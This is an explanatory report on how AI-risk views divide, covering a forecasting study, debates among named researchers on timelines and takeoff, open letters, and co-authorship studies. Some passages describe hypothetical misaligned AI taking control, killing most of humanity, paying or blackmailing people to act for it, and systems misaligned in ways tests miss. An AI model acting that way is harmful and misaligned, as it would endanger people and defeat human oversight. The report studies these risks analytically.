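The forecasts reflect this difference. The concerned group's median forecast was a 12% chance that AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the skeptics' was 0.02%. The medians were much closer for extinction through people's misuse of AI, which doesn't require the AI to have dangerous goals, at 0.5% and 0.03%.

#### How hard it is to kill everyone

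Skeptics often said that even an AI that killed billions of people would struggle to reach everyone, since some live in very remote places. Concerned participants replied that an AI able to kill most people would have reasons to kill the rest, such as preventing retaliation. They added that if it had no robots, it could pay or blackmail people to act for it.

To see how much the difficulty of killing the last survivors contributed to the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave 1%, about ten times the skeptics' figure for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains part of the gap between the groups, but 31 points remain without it.

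#### How well society responds

The skeptics expected early accidents to alarm people, who would then restrain AI before it became a threat to everyone. The concerned participants thought that companies and countries had strong incentives to race ahead, and that governments would find it hard to coordinate.

Neither group consistently expected more AI regulation than the other. The skeptics gave a 10% chance that the American government will require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, while the concerned group gave 80%. On another question about AI regulation, the skeptics gave the higher figure, 50% against 36%. Some skeptics may have expected little regulation because they expected little to go wrong, while trusting society to respond if it had to.

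#### How far to trust a long argument

Both groups believed that an outcome is unlikely if it requires many separate things to happen. Skeptics applied this to extinction, which they said requires a long series of failures, while concerned participants applied it to survival, which they said requires a long series of successes. Teshi, one of the concerned participants, called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure".

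Whether a forecaster lists conditions for disaster or conditions for survival can matter more than any of the individual probabilities. If there are five steps, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The risk of disaster is then about 8% if disaster requires all five steps, but about 92% if survival does. Carlsmith's estimate multiplies six conditions for catastrophe, which is the structure skeptics use, although Carlsmith is worried about the result.

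The groups also started from different historical comparisons. The skeptics thought of how slowly the world usually changes and of past scares such as the Y2K bug. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see AI systems behave dangerously. If METR found the abilities described in its question, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. But if experts chosen by the concerned team agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change.

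Rosenberg and colleagues regard these as differences of worldview that go beyond AI. They don't know whether training, personality, social incentives or something else causes them. Testing the same people on an unrelated subject could show whether they tend to trust long arguments in general or trust these ones because they already find the conclusion plausible.

### How far 22 people can represent a field

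The study can explain why two extreme groups disagree, but it can't show how common either group is. The institute looked for people whose estimates were below 1% or above 10%, which excluded everyone in between. In the AI Impacts survey later that year, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, a somewhat broader outcome than the study's, so a typical researcher probably wouldn't have qualified for either group.

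The groups also differed in profession. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, who are generalists, while the concerned participants knew the AI field well. Superforecasters earn their title by predicting events a year or two ahead, where slow change is usually a good assumption. Some of the differences in worldview may therefore be between forecasters and AI specialists, and wouldn't necessarily appear between worried and unworried AI researchers.

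Many of the estimates were also unstable. One question asked about two incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure is lower than their estimate without any such incidents. One of them gave 90% and another gave 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from the differences within the groups that they were probably measuring many sets of views about AI risk, not two.

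The forecasts date from spring 2023, and AI has since advanced far beyond what many participants expected. Even at the time, the labels were a poor guide to what each group would predict. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, compared with 10% from the concerned group.

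## Debates and joint statements by named researchers

Rosenberg and colleagues gave the participants in their 2023 study pseudonyms, so readers can't check how Blake's or Yael's views have changed since. Researchers who argue under their own names leave a dated record, which readers can use to see what people with the same label disagree about and how much people with opposite labels have in common.

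### Two pessimists on how the danger would arrive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both think AI may permanently take control away from humanity, and a journalist would probably call both of them doomers. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback. In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented in a chat on Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", and the two then argued about it.

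Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double.

One heading in the essay was "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy before the strongest ones existed. The transcript of his discussion with Yudkowsky shows that Christiano thought they disagreed mainly about the years before superintelligent AI exists, rather than about what happens afterward. Yudkowsky thought the economy might look fairly ordinary until one system became capable enough to get far ahead of everyone else.

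Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding evidence that would settle their disagreement. In October 2021, Yudkowsky called one piece of news "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. Two weeks later, they discussed EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

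In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky also gave odds that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8%, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Someone who had found the two men equally credible, and who took these odds as a fair test of their worldviews, should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one (0.16 ÷ 0.08). If AI had failed, the same person should have favored Christiano only slightly, by 0.92 to 0.84. Christiano, a leading "doomer", gave nearly the same odds as the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who gave 8.6%.

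In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano (2022) replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which begins with the agreements. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that dangerous systems could exist soon without any consensus that they are dangerous, and that even a consensus might not lead to a useful response. According to MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, Yudkowsky had already predicted in 2021 that governments wouldn't prepare for AI or coordinate competently.

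Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky were largely about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Christiano expected AI to become gradually better at improving itself, and to contribute a great deal to other work, including alignment research, before self-improvement became extremely fast. Both men thought developers would have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, since nobody could reverse a takeover by a superintelligence. But Christiano thought researchers could learn a great deal from experiments and failures with weaker systems before then, and accused Yudkowsky of sliding from "you get one critical try" to "you can't learn anything beforehand". The two disagreements are connected because a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would give researchers years to practice, while a fast one might leave them very little to practice on.

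The two also differed in how likely they thought disaster was. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an older interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the expected loss from misaligned AI at about 10% of the future's value, or more if AI came soon. He said this was lower than many people who care about AI risk would estimate. Calling both men doomers hides the difference between near certainty and a risk that, in Christiano's example, is worth reducing from 10% to 5%.

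Christiano has become much more alarmed about the near future. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 16, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down, and described the chance of an AI takeover in that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. Otherwise, if a company stopped because its models were going wrong, China might copy them and continue the work.

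In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. Christiano's label stayed the same even though his timeline changed. He has also just joined OpenAI's board, so a writer who sorted people by job, as the makers of "The AI Doc" did, might now put him with the companies.

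### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They expect AI progress to be continuous but to speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they predict that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and end with systems so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

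Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

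Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to being called skeptics, though the press might well use that label. "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics," they told readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, and they thought some of the new admirers had misunderstood it. They predict slow effects even if AI's abilities advance rapidly, so the strength or weakness of a new model neither supports nor refutes their view. Data on how people use AI are more relevant. For example, almost a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

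Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the two sides are real camps. They consider each worldview coherent, warn that mixing the two could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong wholesale. But they say in the same guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that a person can consistently accept one set without the other. Someone could think, without contradiction, that hospitals will take decades to adopt AI and that a misaligned superintelligence would be lethal.

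#### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement that both sides revised, and Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its eleven agreements depend heavily on the term "strong AGI", which the group defined as AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people.

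| Question | What both sides accepted | What still divided them |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Median dates of 2030 to 2035 on one side, and on the other an expectation that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Takeoff speed | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether automated AI research would cause an explosion or run into outside bottlenecks |
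| Alignment difficulty | Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defense | Whether other ways of controlling AI would work on superhuman systems |
| Diffusion | AI will spread gradually until strong AGI exists, and its spread is generally good | Whether strong AGI would overcome the barriers |
| Preferred policy | Audits, openness, protection for whistleblowers, and no AI control of critical systems | More radical measures against superintelligence |

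Two of the agreements are surprising given the labels. The supposed doomers agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good. The supposed skeptics said that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.

The two sides also agreed that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be one if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. They disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is coming soon, so events should eventually lead them to agree, as with Alice and Bob in the previous section. But the second agreement follows partly from the definition of strong AGI, since a system that does virtually everything as well as the best people could hardly leave the economy unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor also think strong AGI depends on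 a system's environment as well as its design, and that it can't be built solely in a laboratory. So they might disagree with Kokotajlo about whether a company had built it.

Both sides thought AI could match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, but they would interpret those results differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scores are poor evidence that AI can do the experts' jobs. Kokotajlo's side also sees a gap between test scores and real work but thinks it is smaller, and regards some of the tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

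#### A year later

One side held the shared prediction about 2029 for less than a year. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared and had moved later, to 2030, by the time of the joint statement. The scenario had always been faster than its writers' median expectations, so its title was not their best guess. The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

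*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 10 all its contributors thought an AI better than a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone close to strong AGI, will exist before 2028. Their forecasts changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

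Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That expectation looks doubtful now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

The two sides disagree more about policy than the joint statement suggested. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, argues for resilience because keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands depends on a single chokepoint. But it also warns that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures later, so Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to such measures is partly conditional on governments making that investment.

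### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Whether a researcher looks like a skeptic depends on whom they are compared with. Ege Erdil, whose model produced the highest growth figure in Cunningham's list, looks like an extreme believer in AI next to most economists but cautious next to Kokotajlo.

Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opens with a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades". At the time, the two were starting Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They were therefore working directly to speed up a technology they expected to take decades, a combination that neither "skeptic" nor "accelerationist" describes well. Erdil is now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

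On November 27, 2026, Patel published a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel found that they agreed on much more than expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%.

Erdil traced the difference to the idea of a *software-only singularity*, in which computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed but AI systems find ever more efficient ways to use them. Each improvement makes the next one easier, until AI makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence justified only a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years. Kokotajlo thought the odds were slightly better than even that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and he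 thought progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected limitations to disappear along the way, such as AI's need for far more data than people require.

Erdil's median date of 2040 was for the automation of all work, while Kokotajlo's 2027 was for the automation of AI research. A headline that set one date against the other would make their views seem further apart than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes six events that a timeline can be about, including the development of a system with particular abilities, its first effects on the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change course.

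A 20% chance is odds of one to four and a 50% chance is even odds, so Kokotajlo's odds of an explosion are at least four times Erdil's. But both estimates are high enough to justify preparing for one. If each thought an explosion had a 50% chance of ending in loss of control, the risk from this route alone would be 10% for Erdil and at least 25% for Kokotajlo. Anyone who counted estimates of 10% or more as pessimistic would then call both of them pessimists. Their real estimates may be further apart, because they also disagreed about how well much more powerful AI systems would treat people and how much it matters that today's systems are mostly nice.

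They agreed that society needs a plan that makes sense in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence go well requires a global treaty. They still differed on policy, because Erdil thought it was too early to pause.

The start of the discussion shows how easily a label can replace a person's view. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AI systems will be in charge in a couple of years. This prediction is still alarming, but it is conditional, and the outcome isn't necessarily death.

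### Patel's change of mind

Patel's own forecast had changed two weeks earlier. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". AI companies were training their models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if the companies were close to an AI that could learn on the job as people do.

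On November 13, 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that by 2030 it would be at least as good as the best experts in every field. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Mathematics was an important reason. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI shows very little sign of being able to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so they value an idea like group theory more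 than a list of proved conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can measure. So persistent searching and combining of known ideas, which AI does well, should be more useful to them than to mathematicians.

Patel also cited Anthropic's report that its model Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

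Narayanan drew a different conclusion from the same Anthropic chart. He argued that AI can take over tasks without automating the whole process, and that automating a process doesn't guarantee faster progress, let alone an explosion. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and the benefits to their users remain unclear. Narayanan expects that even if AI can do every task people can specify, people will still do the hard-to-formalize work between tasks. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it gives people a chance to oversee the process. A closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people could remove that chance, and Narayanan thinks regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. He and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely an explosion is, but both worry about this kind of loop.

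Before the change of mind, Patel doubted that AI would become very capable soon. The closest label for that view is "capability skeptic", though it fits only the short term, since Patel was already "explosively bullish" about the long term. "Optimist" and "pessimist" don't describe the change, because someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 may be either delighted or terrified.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because he thought such models lack basic abilities to learn. Someone can therefore hold a short timeline and still have a fairly low opinion of how useful today's AI is in an office.

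Christiano and Kokotajlo's group made similar changes to their timelines that month, and both called for a pause with new urgency. Christiano explained that a hypothetical future risk had become a severe one within 6 to 12 months. This is what we would expect if their worry depended at least partly on their forecasts and not just on their temperament. But both were worried long before their forecasts changed, so this isn't a clean test.

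### What a label predicts about each person

The table gives nine people's positions on timelines, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty, P(doom) and policy, with the dates of the statements. Narayanan and Kapoor share a row because they mostly write together.

| Researcher | Timeline | Takeoff speed | Alignment difficulty | P(doom) | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo (Nov. 2026) | AI research fully automated in 2027, slightly likelier than not | Probably a large acceleration after that | Companies aren't on track to solve it in time | AI probably takes control in a couple of years unless companies slow down | Industry-wide pause, then an international agreement |
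| Paul Christiano (Nov. 2026) | 1 in 3 for superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | Automated research could cause a rapid explosion | No single current approach has better than even odds | Nearer 10% than 1% for a takeover within a year | Pause algorithmic progress until companies are secure |
| Ege Erdil (Nov. 2026) | Full automation by 2040 (median) | 10–20% chance of a software-only explosion within three years | | | Too early to pause |
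| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025–26) | People still better at many jobs for at least 50 years | No fast takeoff | Unsolved, but people can control AI without solving it | | Resilience |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2025 list) | | | | 10–20% | |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | | | | Argued that AI is an existential threat | |
| Yann LeCun (by 2025) | | Gradual | | Below 0.01% | |
| Melanie Mitchell (2023) | | | | Argued that AI isn't an existential threat | |

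A blank cell doesn't mean the person has no view. Hinton's and LeCun's percentages come from Grey and Segerie's list, which has one number per person. LeCun's view of takeoff comes from the podcast that Koçak and colleagues analyzed. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took opposite sides on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat.

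The label matches the P(doom) column most closely, as expected, because journalists mostly assign it on that basis. But the entries in that column aren't comparable, because Christiano's covers a single year, Kokotajlo's is conditional on what companies do, and Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately gave no probabilities in their original essay.

Kokotajlo and Christiano, the two pessimists with entries, want some kind of pause, and the others with entries don't. Christiano wants a pause that lasts until companies can protect their secrets, while Kokotajlo wants one as a step toward a treaty. Erdil opposes pausing now, which no one could have predicted just from knowing that he takes an explosion seriously.

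The pessimists in the table have the shortest timelines and expect the fastest takeoff, partly because the table includes no company leaders. Many company leaders also expect very powerful AI soon, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's chart shows, and adding a few would considerably weaken the link between pessimism and these expectations. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano were also divided over takeoff speed, even though they had the same label.

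The labels are least useful for describing views on how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Narayanan and Kapoor all say that nobody has solved alignment. They disagree about whether something else would keep people safe if alignment failed. The answers about the off switch in Field's survey are consistent with this.

These cases can't show how common any combination of views is, because they were chosen for the unusual detail in which the people involved wrote about their disagreements. The cases also overlap, since Kokotajlo is in two of them and Patel both interviewed Christiano and hosted the discussion with Erdil. Prominent people may hold more extreme or more carefully worked-out views than their colleagues, since either can make someone prominent.

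The format also affects how much researchers seem to disagree. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could have argued either side of the Munk Debate, depending on whether 5% counts as a threat, and the audience would have seen either a pessimist or a skeptic. Joint statements tend to overstate agreement, because the people who write them want to find common ground and can leave out whatever they dispute. Their agreement on audits and openness is more informative than the length of the list, because either side could have rejected those policies without changing its forecasts.

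## Who signs and publishes together

An open letter leaves out even more of its signers' views than a joint statement does, because most signers don't help write it and can only sign or refuse. But signing a letter and coauthoring a paper both leave public records, which can show whether researchers who share a label also act together.

### Four open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit chaired by Max Tegmark, organized the March 2023 and October 2025 letters in the table. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the other two.

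| Date | Demand | Some of the signers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi |
| May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Bill Gates |
| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Daron Acemoglu, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry |
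| November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker, Tegmark, Nate Soares, Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos) |

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the first letter drew more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures on the call to prohibit superintelligence. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the newest statement had more than 1,000 after six days.

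People's labels don't match well with what they sign. Daniela Amodei, whom "The AI Doc" placed with the optimists, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. So did Bill Gates, whom García-Orosa and colleagues give as an example of someone who plays down the risks. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority but proposes no policy, so people who want to stop building AI and people who run AI companies could both sign it.

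Acemoglu, whose growth forecast was the lowest in Cunningham's list, signed the letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The two are compatible, because his forecast covers ten years of fairly limited automation, while the letter is about systems that would outperform everyone. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed the letter.

### One demand, opposed reasons

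For a paper in an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers of the March 2023 letter and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Alan Winfield signed to get regulators' attention, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. The signers' worries included misinformation, lost jobs and people's unhealthy attachment to chatbots.

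Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Even so, counting everyone who signed the letter as expecting catastrophe would give far too high a number.

The signers of the October 2025 letter also objected to superintelligence for different reasons. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. Proof that such a machine was safe might satisfy Russell but not Moore. Another signer, the former White House security official Jon Wolfsthal, objected to presenting the discussion as a struggle between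 "so called doomers and optimists".

The statement against Anthropic came out on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists all signed it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

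Some of them want opposite things from Anthropic. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wants it to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too, according to the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Dellinger's *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (2026) reports that Verdon, the accelerationist, worries that Anthropic will lock other companies into safety requirements. Both men want to limit Anthropic's power, but the kind of strict safety law that would please Aguirre would alarm Verdon.

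Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, could sign alongside Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, because the wording is compatible with both views. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which could mean rules that are too weak or too strict. It also accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it. Signers can make this charge of inconsistency whether they believe the warning and consider Anthropic reckless or think the warning is a sales pitch.

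This makes shared signatures poor evidence of shared beliefs. A statement with 1,000 signers links 499,500 pairs of people (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). One of those pairs is Verdon, a leading accelerationist, and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US and campaigns for a pause. An analyst who treated every link as agreement would put them in the same camp.

### Similar fears, different signatures

Hendrycks, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and both Amodeis signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2026 the first four signed the statement against the Amodeis' company. This could have happened without any of the six changing their mind about extinction.

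Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote in 2026 that AI could kill all humans and personally put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. The Future of Life Institute quotes this in its criticism of the company. Hubinger and Soares both take extinction seriously, but Hubinger works for Anthropic and Soares signed a statement condemning it, a difference no one could infer from their P(doom) estimates.

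A person may also agree with a statement but dislike its tone. Nathan Lambert, who advocates AI models that anyone can download, thinks Anthropic is "power seeking" but found the statement too strong to sign. Hendrycks says that many safety groups agreed privately but felt they couldn't sign without risking relationships or future funding. As the organizer, Hendrycks has an interest in making support look wider than the list of signatories, and Dellinger quotes no group that confirms this claim. If it is right, the list undercounts agreement among people the press would call pessimists.

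People with very different fears can also reach similar verdicts on Anthropic. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that the company has always fallen short on preventing harm because it concentrates too much on future catastrophes and too little on the failures of current systems. Tegmark complains that Anthropic doesn't act on its warnings of catastrophe.

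### Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics

Writing a paper together takes much more commitment than signing a letter. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They describe safety research as work on controlling highly capable systems and preventing catastrophe, and ethics research as work on present harms such as bias and unaccountable decisions.

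The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those whose main topic was neither field, leaving 6,442 papers. Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list, so a pure safety paper scored 1 and a pure ethics paper scored 0. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed.

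Roytburg and Miller then scored the authors by their papers and linked those who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main measure was *homophily*, the share of links that join two people from the same field, and it came to 83.1%.

That figure is consistent with a network in which every author is either a safety or an ethics researcher, and safety researchers make up about 55% of the ends of links. If authors were paired at random, about half of the links would join two researchers on the same side (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), so safety and ethics researchers work with their own side much more than chance would predict.

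Some of the excess comes from the method. An author's score depends on that author's papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, which makes their scores more similar. Two pure authors from opposite fields can't have written a paper together, because that paper would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random among authors, but shuffling also removes this similarity, so the check can't correct for it. Labels from another source, such as an author's doctoral department or earlier papers, would avoid the problem.

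Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had a record that mixed the two fields, though one stray keyword was enough for a record to count as mixed. The best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was still 86.4% with shuffled field labels, so most of that concentration comes from the network as a whole rather than from the split between the fields.

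Chains of co-authors show a modest separation between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. Pairs within ethics were slightly less likely to be connected this closely, at 15.0%, partly because the ethics network is itself loosely connected.

### A community with its own funders and terms

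Safety and ethics researchers also publish different kinds of work. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Between 2020 and 2025, safety's share of the papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, passing ethics' share. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Race was mentioned in 8 of the 2,182 safety papers.

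The contrast between 11% and 78% comes partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as work on harms to people and groups, and gave each paper only one main field. They also defined safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller, who counted robustness and interpretability as part of it. Silva and Oduro put work on making narrow or deployed models robust and explainable in a separate class. So the size of the safety field, and probably its distance from ethics, depends partly on how researchers define the fields.

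Silva and Oduro also describe a 2023 study in which Ahmed and colleagues treat AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a group held together by shared commitments and ways of producing knowledge. Its members are concerned with long-term and catastrophic risk, use similar methods and depend on overlapping networks of funders. The community developed mainly outside universities and has its own terminology, which fits Field's finding that many AI experts didn't know its terms. If Hendrycks's remark about groups afraid of losing funding is accurate, dependence on funders may affect what members say in public.

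According to Silva and Oduro's summary, Gebru and Torres trace AI safety to overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that promise a technological utopia and warn of an apocalypse. On this account, people who long for superintelligence and people who dread it belong to the same intellectual tradition. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about that shared origin, people within the tradition can disagree about whether to build superintelligence.

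These studies are the strongest evidence that some camps exist as social groups, but the camps aren't optimists and pessimists. Safety and ethics researchers both warn about AI, and an enthusiast who writes about neither subject wouldn't appear in Roytburg and Miller's network. The split they measured is much closer to Schneier and Sanders's distinction between "doomsayers" and "reformers".

### Do separate communities hold opposite views?

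Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Silva and Oduro asked anyone for a forecast, so this evidence doesn't show that safety and ethics researchers disagree about timelines or alignment difficulty. If half of each field expected AGI before 2035, knowing a researcher's field wouldn't help you guess whether that researcher did, even if the two fields never published together. Members of one community can also disagree sharply, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did about takeoff speed.

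Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two arguments. Many ethics researchers think work on extinction risk diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. These disputes are about priorities and methods, so the two sides could have them even if they agreed on when AGI will arrive.

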